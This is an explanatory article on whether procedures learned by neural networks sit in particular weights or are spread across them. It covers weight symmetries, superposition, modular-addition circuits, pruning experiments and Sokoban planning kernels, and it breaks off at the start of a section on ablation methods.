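# Are learned procedures stored in particular neural network weights or spread across them?

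## What it means for a procedure to be stored in weights

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Programmers write the code that does the multiplying and adding, but a training process sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them a little after each batch of examples, until the outputs are mostly right. After training, the weights stay fixed.

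Neural networks can learn to add numbers, check whether brackets match and plan moves in a game without anyone programming in the rules. A small group of weights might do the adding, in which case an engineer with the right tools could find that group, remove it or copy it elsewhere. Or the adding might result only from many weights acting together, each of which also does other work. Researchers have reported evidence for both possibilities. Their disagreement is partly real and partly due to different meanings of "stored".

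A procedure here means a way of turning many different inputs into correct outputs, whereas a fact is a single association, such as Paris being the capital of France. Asking one question in a few different ways will show fairly well whether a network holds a fact. No single question can show that it can add, because a network that answers 42 to "17 + 25" may simply have memorised that sum. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a large network could in principle store the answers as 10,000 separate facts. The sign that it has learned a procedure is that it also gives correct answers for pairs left out of its training. So a researcher has to define a procedure by a range of inputs and the behaviour expected on them, and any claim that a network has learned the procedure depends on the range chosen.

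### The parts of a network

The basic element of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. The function that matters most below is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input while the weights stay fixed. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and the layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers. If W is the table of a layer's weights, b the list of its biases, and x the list of its inputs, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b).

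Today's language models are transformers, which have a little more structure. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, at each token's position, one long list of numbers called the residual stream. In the small language model Pythia-70m the list has 512 entries. Every layer reads from this list and adds its own result back:

new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

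Nothing else in the architecture acts on the stream, so *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats it as the transformer's main communication channel. The attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head's weights determine which other tokens the head draws on and what it copies from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately, after the heads have added their output to the stream.

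When researchers report locating a procedure in a model, the location could be a single weight, a neuron, a head or an entire layer. It could also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of activations, such as 0.7 times the first activation plus 0.7 times the second. Here, "unit" means whatever a study counts as one part.

### Three pictures of storage

In the simplest picture, a procedure such as addition has its own few weights, much as a subroutine has its own lines in a program. Deleting those weights would leave the network unable to add but would not affect anything else it does.

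The rival picture, in which a procedure spreads over many weights that also serve other purposes, goes back to the connectionists, who revived neural networks as models of the mind in the 1980s. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, described a memory built from many simple elements that excite and inhibit one another through modifiable connections. A year later, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the standard definition of a distributed representation: each thing is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many things, whereas in a local representation one element stands for one thing. They also wrote that a pattern that is not currently active does not exist anywhere. The network can re-create it because the connection strengths have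 changed in the right way, but since every connection helps store many patterns, nobody can point to where a particular one is stored.

Hinton and colleagues gave a statistical explanation of how many patterns can share the same weights without erasing each other. To store a new pattern, the network changes a very large number of weights very slightly. Suppose it changes 100 weights by 0.01 each, always in the direction that helps the new pattern. When that pattern comes up again, the changes add up to 1. For an unrelated pattern, about half of them help and half hinder, so they mostly cancel and leave something on the order of 0.1. The same arithmetic makes the network generalise. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, it will to some extent treat gorillas as liking onions too, because the patterns for the two animals overlap.

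These authors expected a network to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". So the first two pictures can both be true of one network, depending on how large a part of it one considers.

There is a third picture, on which no part has the procedure at all and only the interaction of the parts produces it. A tiny case makes this less mysterious than it sounds. Take two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and ask for an output of 1 when exactly one of them is on. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

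A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)  output = A − 2B

In a small network with two inputs, neuron A counts how many are on, and neuron B outputs 1 only when both are on. Neither neuron computes "exactly one input is on". The output neuron computes this by subtracting twice B's value from A's. Without B, the network only counts. If the same neurons sit inside a network with a million others, they are a tiny share of the whole, and the procedure is highly localised. The claim that only the interaction between parts produces the procedure therefore depends on the size of the parts, and it can become false when these neurons are grouped into one part.

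A distributed procedure can still be understood, though people often assume otherwise. We can fully explain the network above even though neither hidden neuron carries out the procedure alone. Hinton and colleagues could likewise explain, without identifying any single weight that stores what was learned, why learning about chimpanzees should carry over to gorillas. Philosophers have debated the separate question of whether this kind of storage leaves room for discrete beliefs or rules.

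### Three notions of localisation

"Is it localised?" runs together three properties that a survey of the research on language models, posted in August 2026, pulls apart.

One kind of localisation is representational, meaning that the relevant information can be read out from a few units. The usual evidence is that a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict the right value on new inputs from those units alone. This shows that the information is available there, but it could also be available elsewhere, so a stronger claim requires a comparison with other sets of units of the same size. The probe's success also doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

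Causal localisation shows that a network uses particular units to produce a behaviour. The researcher switches off a few units or overwrites their activations, and the behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicted. Such an experiment can show that the units are necessary (the behaviour fails without them) or that they are sufficient (they can produce it by themselves), but one does not imply the other. If a network has a spare copy of a mechanism, neither copy will look necessary.

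A procedure is editably localised if changing only a small region of the weights alters the behaviour across the whole range of inputs that define the procedure and leaves other behaviour alone. Testing this also requires a comparison with edits to other regions, since a good enough optimiser may find one that works equally well. A successful edit shows that the region gives control over the behaviour, but not that the behaviour was stored there before the edit.

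None of the three claims implies the others, and each is meaningful only if it specifies the units, how many of them it allows (its budget), and which test counts as success. The budget is easy to overlook. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 weights on sequences of brackets. In a network of that design, one MLP neuron has 64 input weights and 64 output weights, about a tenth of one per cent of the total. A whole MLP layer has 256 such neurons and 32,768 weights, nearly a third of the network. Tracing a procedure to one layer therefore allows 256 times as many weights as tracing it to one neuron. Because budgets can differ this much, the most informative kind of result is a curve of effect size for one unit, ten, a hundred, and so on.

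### One function, two sets of weights

A network small enough to check by hand shows that whether a procedure counts as stored in particular weights can depend on the choice of units. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and no ReLU, so it only multiplies and adds. Its two jobs are to copy x₁ to output 1 and x₂ to output 2.

The obvious solution sets each hidden unit equal to one input and each output equal to one hidden unit:

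h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂  and then  y₁ = h₁, y₂ = h₂

In the purest form of the first picture of storage, both weight tables are identity matrices, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each job has its own hidden unit and its own two non-zero weights. If a researcher deletes hidden unit 1 by setting its activation to zero, the outputs become 0 and x₂, which removes the first job without affecting the second.

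Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and let the next layer rotate back:

h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, y₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

Substituting the first line into the second gives y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ again, so the two networks agree exactly on every input. But all eight weights are now non-zero, each of size 0.707, and deletion has quite different effects.

| | Outputs of the first network | Outputs of the rotated network |
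|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and x₂ |
| Hidden unit 1 deleted | 0 and x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
| Hidden unit 2 deleted | x₁ and 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 and (x₂ − x₁)/2 |

With inputs 3 and 1, the rotated network without hidden unit 1 outputs 2 and 2. Both jobs fail, and each output now blends the two inputs. From the deletion results alone, a researcher would call the jobs localised in the first network and distributed in the second. But the intact networks compute the same function, so their behaviour could not have shown whether the jobs were localised or distributed.

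The conclusion that the rotated network is distributed also depends on analyzing single hidden units. If we analyze directions instead and remove the hidden layer's component along (h₁ + h₂)/√2, the outputs become 0 and x₂, as in the first network. The copying of x₁ is therefore localized to one direction, which is diagonal to the hidden-unit axes.

The three notions also lead to different conclusions here. Hidden unit 1 of the rotated network is a poor readout of x₁, because it accounts for only half of the variation in x₁ if the two inputs vary independently and by the same amount. As the table shows, deleting single units does not isolate a job. But doubling the two weights that feed output 1 is enough to make that output twice x₁, and it leaves output 2 unchanged. The same edit takes one weight in the first network. So if an edit may change up to two of the eight weights, the rotated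 network has editable localisation for a job that deleting its hidden units could not separate from the other one.

### Which changes are free in real networks

The rotation changed the weights but left the output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes across common network designs. A linear network like the one above allows any invertible transformation of the hidden layer, provided the next layer applies the inverse. If real networks had the same freedom everywhere, it would be pointless to ask which neuron does what.

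Rotating the hidden layer can change a network's outputs when there is a ReLU between the layers. If we add one to the hidden layer of the example and keep the inputs positive, the first network still works because its hidden activations are the same as its inputs. The rotated network no longer does. For inputs 1 and 3, its first hidden unit should be −2/√2, but the ReLU replaces that with zero, so the outputs are 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 3. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special. Interpretability researchers call this a privileged basis.

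Two kinds of change to a layer of ReLU neurons leave the network's output the same. The first is permutation, in which neurons swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of d neurons has d! equivalent orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, so ten neurons have 3,628,800. The second is positive scaling. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the output, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z). Scaling fails for sigmoid and tanh, which lack this property, although a tanh neuron's incoming weights and bias can change sign if its outgoing weights do too.

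Zhao and colleagues report a proof that, in a two-layer ReLU network, permutation and scaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing what the network computes, except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on at exactly the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can allow other, less obvious changes. For example, a neuron whose total input is never positive always outputs zero, and many different weights produce that output.

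Neither permutation nor scaling changes how many neurons a procedure takes up, but both limit other claims about localisation. Because neurons can be permuted, "neuron 17" has no meaning from one training run to the next. Scaling undermines any argument based on the size of individual weights, because a researcher who looks for a procedure in the largest weights could get a different answer from a network that computes the same function with some neurons rescaled.

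The weights inside an attention head can change in more ways without affecting what the head does. A head computes how much to attend to each token by comparing two transformed versions of the tokens, called queries and keys, and only the product of the two weight matrices affects the result. An invertible transformation applied to the first matrix can therefore be undone in the second, and the same is true of the pair of matrices that determine what the head copies. The heads in a layer can also be reordered. A whole head is thus a well-defined unit, even though a single weight within it means little.

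In real transformers, the residual stream comes closest to the rotation example. Layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, so one can rotate the whole stream and adjust every weight table that touches it to compensate. But most transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, one version of this step, divides the stream by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation does change the effect of those gains, so *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts them among the things that can tie the stream to particular axes. If the gains are folded into the weights that come next, as McCann did, the stream can be rotated without changing what the network computes.

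Separately trained models do seem to represent similar information in differently rotated residual streams. McCann took nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting weights and looked for the single rotation that best mapped one copy's residual stream onto another's. The rotations were large and statistically resembled random ones. McCann also tested a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. An autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than a constant guess would have. After a single rotation of those activations, it worked nearly as well as it had on the first copy.

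On this account, the coordinates of the residual stream should be no more informative than random directions, but in practice some are. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* describes outlier dimensions, single coordinates whose removal markedly damages performance. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* rules out normalisation and rounding error as the cause and tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows this in a small experiment with the data and starting point held fixed. Rotating the coordinates made no difference to plain gradient descent beyond rounding error, but it changed the matrix that Adam arrived at by about a third of its size. Reordering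 the axes or flipping their signs did not affect Adam's result.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how special the axes are by comparing 12 language models on 627 sentences. They matched each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another, then measured how strongly the two were correlated on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation of one model's axes. This drop is small but unlikely to be an accident, since it appeared in every pair of models. The best rotation they could find did considerably better than the models' own axes. These findings seem compatible with McCann's result, since a rotation can look random overall and still leave slightly more agreement than chance. For most purposes, then, the choice of axes for the residual stream is approximately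 arbitrary, and a claim that a procedure uses "only five coordinates" of the stream deserves more suspicion than a claim that it uses only five MLP neurons.

### More features than dimensions

In the rotated network, the diagonal direction could still be found, and rotating back would have given each job its own unit again. Things can also share units in a way that no rotation can undo.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what a network does when it has more features to represent than dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network can use, such as a floppy ear in a picture. Their model compresses a list of features x into a smaller hidden layer h = Wx and is trained to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), using the transpose of the same weights. Each feature therefore has a direction in the hidden layer, and the overlap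 between two directions determines how much one feature interferes with the readout of the other.

Take three equally important features and only two hidden dimensions. Three directions cannot all be at right angles in a plane. They can, however, sit at 120 degrees to one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle seen from the centre. Each direction then overlaps fully with itself and by minus one half with each of the others. Switch on feature 1 alone, and before the ReLU the readout is

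1, −½, −½

The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero and leaves 1, 0, 0, which is correct. The network has therefore recovered all three feature values from two dimensions.

This arrangement distorts the output when more than one feature is on. If features 1 and 2 are on together, the readout before the ReLU is ½, ½, −1, so both come out at half strength. If all three are on, their directions cancel and the hidden layer is exactly zero, the same as when no feature is on. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is off most of the time and two are seldom on at once. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition.

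The ReLU is essential. In a purely linear version, overlap counts as an error whatever its sign. Under the formula Elhage and colleagues use for the linear case, the full-size triangle has a total squared error of 6 × ¼ = 1.5 over the three features, whereas giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third has an error of 1. Shrinking the triangle can reduce its error to 1 but no lower, so a linear network gains nothing by representing the extra feature. With the ReLU, the triangle's error falls to zero, assuming only one feature is on at a time.

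Networks learned arrangements of this kind during training. The toy model had two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were often on, it represented only the two most important. When each feature was off 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, even though at most n can be exactly at right angles.

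Superposition makes localisation harder than rotation does. If we turn the triangle so that feature 1 points along the axis of hidden unit 1, then delete that unit, feature 1 disappears, as intended. But features 2 and 3 also had a component along that axis, so their readouts fall to three quarters of their original strength. In the rotated network, we could solve the problem by removing directions instead of units. That doesn't help here, because hidden unit 1 is already feature 1's direction, and removing any feature's direction weakens the other two. Deleting hidden unit 2 instead leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, since either one now produces a readout of one quarter for both. With only two hidden units, no choice of axes gives each of the three features its own unit.

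A procedure is something a network does, and Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can compute in superposition as well as represent features that way. In their example, circuits that calculated the absolute values of many inputs shared neurons because there were too few for each circuit to have its own. They suggested that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser one, in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, a procedure could be compact in the larger network but spread across the actual weights, and researchers would have to recover the compact version from those weights. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their toy results would generalise to real networks, and researchers still dispute how much, if at all, superposition explains the mixed responses of real neurons.

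## Small networks trained on tasks with a known solution

When a network does only one small arithmetic or logic task, researchers know in advance what a correct procedure looks like and can search the weights for it. The best-studied task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 20 gives 7.

### Addition as rotation

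In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task. It had four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and roughly 226,000 weights in total. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking". Memorised examples could not explain the accuracy on unseen pairs, so Nanda and colleagues searched the weights for a procedure.

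They found that the network places each number on a circle. Its embedding table, which turns tokens into the starting values of the residual stream, converts the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is called the frequency, and increasing a by 1 moves the point k/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Full turns change neither the sine nor the cosine, so sums that differ by 113 give the same point.

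The attention heads and the MLP add the angles by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then score every candidate answer c with a third:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly, because at any frequency some wrong answer is only 1/113 of a turn from the right one and scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency scores much lower at others. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

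A few lines of trigonometry can describe the procedure, but it uses every stage of the network, and no stage could do the addition alone. The embedding table stores the circles, two of the attention heads and most of the MLP neurons do the multiplication, and the output weights compare the result with each candidate.

The MLP is tidier. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation. Frequency 14, for example, had 44 neurons. The output weights used almost nothing from the MLP except ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues discarded everything outside those directions, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by half. When they removed the ten directions instead, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the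 same probability. This is strong causal localisation, but mostly of the procedure's result, because the ten directions carry sines and cosines of a + b that earlier weights have already computed.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the procedure as it formed. Throughout training, they deleted the five frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the loss kept falling even with the frequencies deleted, so the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, deleting them raised the loss more and more, although accuracy on unseen pairs had not yet risen. That accuracy jumped only after weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, had removed the memorised answers. For thousands of passes, the same weights therefore held both memorised sums and a working procedure for addition, though the procedure could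 not be detected from the network's accuracy.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

Networks can also learn other procedures for this task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers with a modulus of 59. They call the trigonometric procedure the Clock. It requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. In some networks, they fixed the attention so that it could only average the two inputs, and these networks learned a different procedure.

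An ordinary clock face shows how averaging can be enough. The hours 2 and 4 add up to 6, and their midpoint lies towards the 3. So does the midpoint of 1 and 5, which also add up to 6, though it is closer to the centre. The hours 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is also 6 on a clock, and their midpoint lies towards the 9. All three midpoints fall on one line through the centre, and each possible sum has its own line. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, whichever side of the centre it falls. This requires absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around the lines look like slices.

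Its scores differ from the Clock's by one factor:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))  Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, even though their sums differ. Networks compensate by running several copies of the procedure at different frequencies. A Pizza network answered 32.8 per cent of the sums correctly when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of its embedding, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

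The choice of algorithm depended on the design of the network. Zhong and colleagues varied how far attention could depart from a fixed average, and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention gained freedom. In wider networks, the switch required more freedom. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and about a tenth of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their procedures for later study. Knowing one correct solution in advance is therefore of limited help, since most of these networks had found another.

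How different the solutions are depends partly on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the various circuits. It also notes that the number of frequencies varies with the architecture, with one-layer transformers using far fewer than one-layer networks without attention. Even if one algorithm covers them all, a researcher who wants to remove or copy the procedure has to work with the particular weights that carry it out.

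### How training decides the number of neurons

Two networks can also use the same algorithm but spread it across very different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) show that the number depends on the learning rule, which consists of the method that computes a correction for each weight and the optimiser that turns those corrections into updates. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31.

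To measure how evenly the first hidden layer shares the work, they took the size a of each neuron's outgoing weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and computed the participation ratio over the layer's n neurons:

PR = (sum of a)² / (n × sum of a²)

Suppose a layer has four neurons, all of size 1. The sizes add up to 4, and so do their squares, so PR = 4²/(4 × 4) = 1. If the sizes are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the sum is still 4, but the squares add up to 10, so PR = 4²/(4 × 10) = 0.4. Multiplying PR by n gives an effective number of neurons, which is 4 in the even layer and 1.6 in the uneven one.

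The layer had about 154 effective neurons out of 256 when trained with ordinary backpropagation and the Adam optimiser, and about 84 neurons were almost unused. With deep feedback control, the effective number was about 235. In this method, a controller pushes the network's output towards the target during training, and each layer learns from the push it receives. Because the two methods differ in many ways, Sager and colleagues also tested a single change to backpropagation. Backpropagation gives some neurons much larger corrections than others, and the researchers rescaled the corrections to be the same size for every neuron in the layer. The effective number rose to 254.

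The proposed explanation is that learning competes with weight decay. A neuron stays in use if its corrections are large relative to its decay, and otherwise it fades. Two control experiments support this. In the first, adjusting only the decay for each neuron, without changing the corrections, spread the work just as evenly. In the second, equalising the corrections while preserving each neuron's ratio of correction to decay kept the work concentrated.

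The size of outgoing weights is a doubtful measure by itself because ReLU neurons can be rescaled, so Sager and colleagues also deleted each neuron in turn and applied the same formula to the effects on the correct answer's score. The contrast was smaller but still large.

| | Reference rule | Equalised corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, by outgoing weights | 154 | 254 |
| Effective neurons, by effect of deletion | about 108 | about 205 |
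| Accuracy on unseen sums | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons deleted, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Training passes needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

The almost unused neurons helped with new learning. When Sager and colleagues removed them from reference networks before teaching subtraction, learning took nearly twice as long.

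The evidence that all these networks use the same algorithm is good but incomplete. A sum of cosines fitted to the output scores classified every unseen pair correctly under both rules in the table, and a test from Zhong and colleagues ruled out the Pizza algorithm. However, the fitted cosines explained only 57 per cent of the variation in the scores under the reference rule and 42 per cent with equalised corrections.

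A procedure can be spread evenly across a layer even when a small fraction of the neurons would be enough to carry it out. In networks with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, the effective number was 332 under the reference rule and 2,046 with equalised corrections. Sager and colleagues then pruned the layer, always removing the neuron whose loss did the least harm. On average, 73 neurons were enough to add with 95 per cent accuracy in the reference networks, and 171, less than a tenth of the layer, were enough in the equalised ones. A claim about localisation should therefore specify whether it concerns how many neurons share the procedure or how many would be enough.

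The layout can also change with further training. Sager and colleagues took a finished reference network and continued training it with equalised corrections. Within 300 passes, its participation ratio rose from 0.60 to above 0.95, while its accuracy stayed above 98 per cent.

### Two procedures in one network

A network that only adds can't be used to test whether one procedure can be removed without harming another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with a task made up of several subtasks, each of which is to compute the parity of a set of bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Each input has six control bits and 18 task bits, with three task bits assigned to each control bit. When only control bit 0 is on, the correct output is the parity of its three task bits. When control bits 0, 1 and 2 are on together, the correct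 output is the parity of all nine of their task bits. They trained networks with two hidden layers on the six simple subtasks and on two compound ones, {0,1,2} and {3,4,5}, which share no bits.

They then tried to keep {0,1,2} and remove {3,4,5}. They deleted each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on {0,1,2} changed, and pruned the neurons that changed it least. Accuracy on {0,1,2} soon fell, but 1,000 steps of retraining could restore it even after quite heavy pruning.

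This recovery shows that part of the original mechanism had survived. The compound task is very hard to learn from scratch, and 1,000 steps of retraining on compound examples are far too few to do it. In a larger version of the problem, none of 40 networks learned a compound task when trained on it alone, but 27 of 40 did when also trained on its simple parts.

The same test showed that the unwanted task had often survived too. Michaud and colleagues pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore 98 per cent accuracy on {0,1,2}. In many networks, brief retraining could then recover some performance on {3,4,5}. Some neurons mattered to tasks from both families. In other networks, the same pruning removed {3,4,5} permanently. The outcome varied with the width of the network and with the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The task itself therefore does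 not require the two procedures to share neurons, but ordinary training does not favour keeping them separate.

Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks for another 10,000 steps on {0,1,2} alone, with a group-sparsity penalty added to the loss. For each neuron, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5. It pushes as hard on a neuron with small weights as on one with large weights, so it drives whole neurons to zero, whereas a penalty on the squares would weaken as the weights shrank. Afterwards the networks could lose many more neurons and still do {0,1,2}, and retraining could not recover {3,4,5} at any level of pruning. Because the extra training changed the weights, this result shows that {0,1,2} can fit into a few neurons but is little evidence of where it was stored before. Other researchers have trained transformers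 with most of their weights held at zero from the start.

Michaud and colleagues pruned a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, to keep only its ability to predict Python code. They removed either the parts that mattered least for Python, as estimated from the model's gradients, or parts chosen at random. Choosing by estimated importance worked better at first, but after some retraining the two models performed about equally well. They take this as a sign that the model has no separate set of Python neurons. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pruning removed coordinates of the residual stream as well as neurons. The estimate agreed fairly well with the actual effect of deletion for neurons (a correlation of 0.80) but hardly at all for the stream's coordinates (0.05), so choosing coordinates by estimated importance was close to choosing them at random.

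### A learned strategy for Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Solving it takes something closer to a strategy than addition and parity do, since those are calculations with a fixed answer. Two 2025 studies examined networks that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner or a model of the rules. Both networks have three layers, which run three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one activation for each square of the board.

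Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the network forms plans. They trained probes on the activations at a single square to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, and adding the activations at neighbouring squares hardly helped. Across the whole board, the predictions formed paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Changing the activations that encoded a plan also steered the player's moves. These results are evidence of both representational and causal localisation in activations, but they don't show which weights build the plan.

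Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, took up that question with a network of the same design, released with *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They could read the plan directly from individual channels. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Of the 96 channels, 59 carried planned paths. When they wiped these channels' memory of earlier steps, the network solved 57.6 per cent fewer levels. The drop was 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 of the path channels chosen at random.

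Labelling the channels made it possible to interpret the weights between them. These weights are arranged in kernels, small grids that determine how one channel's values around a square affect another channel's value at that square.

| Weights | What they do | Test beyond reading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder kernels | Start short path segments beside boxes, targets and the player | None on the kernels themselves |
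| Straight extension kernels | Lengthen a path by one square in the same direction | Strengthening the extension kernels 1.4 times let the network solve a 40 × 40 level |
| Turn extension kernels | Continue a path in a new direction, more weakly | Strengthened in the same test |
| Kernels between rival directions | Let the stronger of two paths suppress the other | Setting them to zero left both paths active |

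The extension kernels also correct paths that run into a wall. Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the kernels pass these values back along the blocked path, erasing it and letting another route replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at one such wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

The test on the 40 × 40 level is the most impressive, because the network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from the weights that stronger extension kernels would keep longer paths stable, and the prediction held. However, they had to replace the network's output stage with a small probe to run it on a larger board. The test of the rival kernels used a single level, built to have two equally good routes. Both kinds of kernel also appeared in four other networks trained from different seeds.

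Whether this counts as localised again depends on the unit. Planning takes up well over half of the channels, as one might expect in a network that does nothing else, but identifiable kernels carry out the individual steps. This is partly because the network applies the same kernel at every square, so it can store a rule such as "continue one square to the right" once and use it everywhere. Its nonlinear functions also act on each channel separately, so the channels form a privileged basis. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, however, and they describe their account as partial.

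### From small networks to large ones

Results from small networks carry over to large ones most safely when they refute a general claim. For example, one clear counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a task determines how many neurons a network will use for it. Researchers can also test their methods on small networks. If an ablation or a probe gives misleading results on a network whose algorithm they know, they have little reason to trust it on one whose algorithm is unknown.

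Small networks are a poor guide to how often language models store procedures in particular weights rather than spread across them. The networks trained on addition had hundreds of neurons for one task, whereas a language model has to fit many procedures into the same weights, which makes overlap more likely. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and bigger circuits, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. For most of what a language model does, nobody can write down the correct procedure to look for, and more than one circuit explanation may fit the same behaviour.

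The learning rule seems to have a similar influence in at least somewhat larger networks. Sager and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters using Adam and the same form of weight decay as in their reference rule, and 24 per cent of its MLP neurons ended up almost unused. Balancing the decay for each neuron cut this to 1.3 per cent and slightly improved the model's predictions. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the corrections, the figure was 0.9 per cent. The number of neurons a researcher counts behind an ability in a language model therefore depends partly on the optimiser.

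## Ablation: removing parts of a network

Ablation, one of the main tools for studying language models, is disabling part of a trained network and measuring what it can no longer do. Neuroscientists have long reasoned this way from brain injuries. Even if removing a part destroys one ability and spares the rest, that part may not have stored the ability. The result can be misleading for several reasons, starting with the method of removal.

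### Three ways to remove a part

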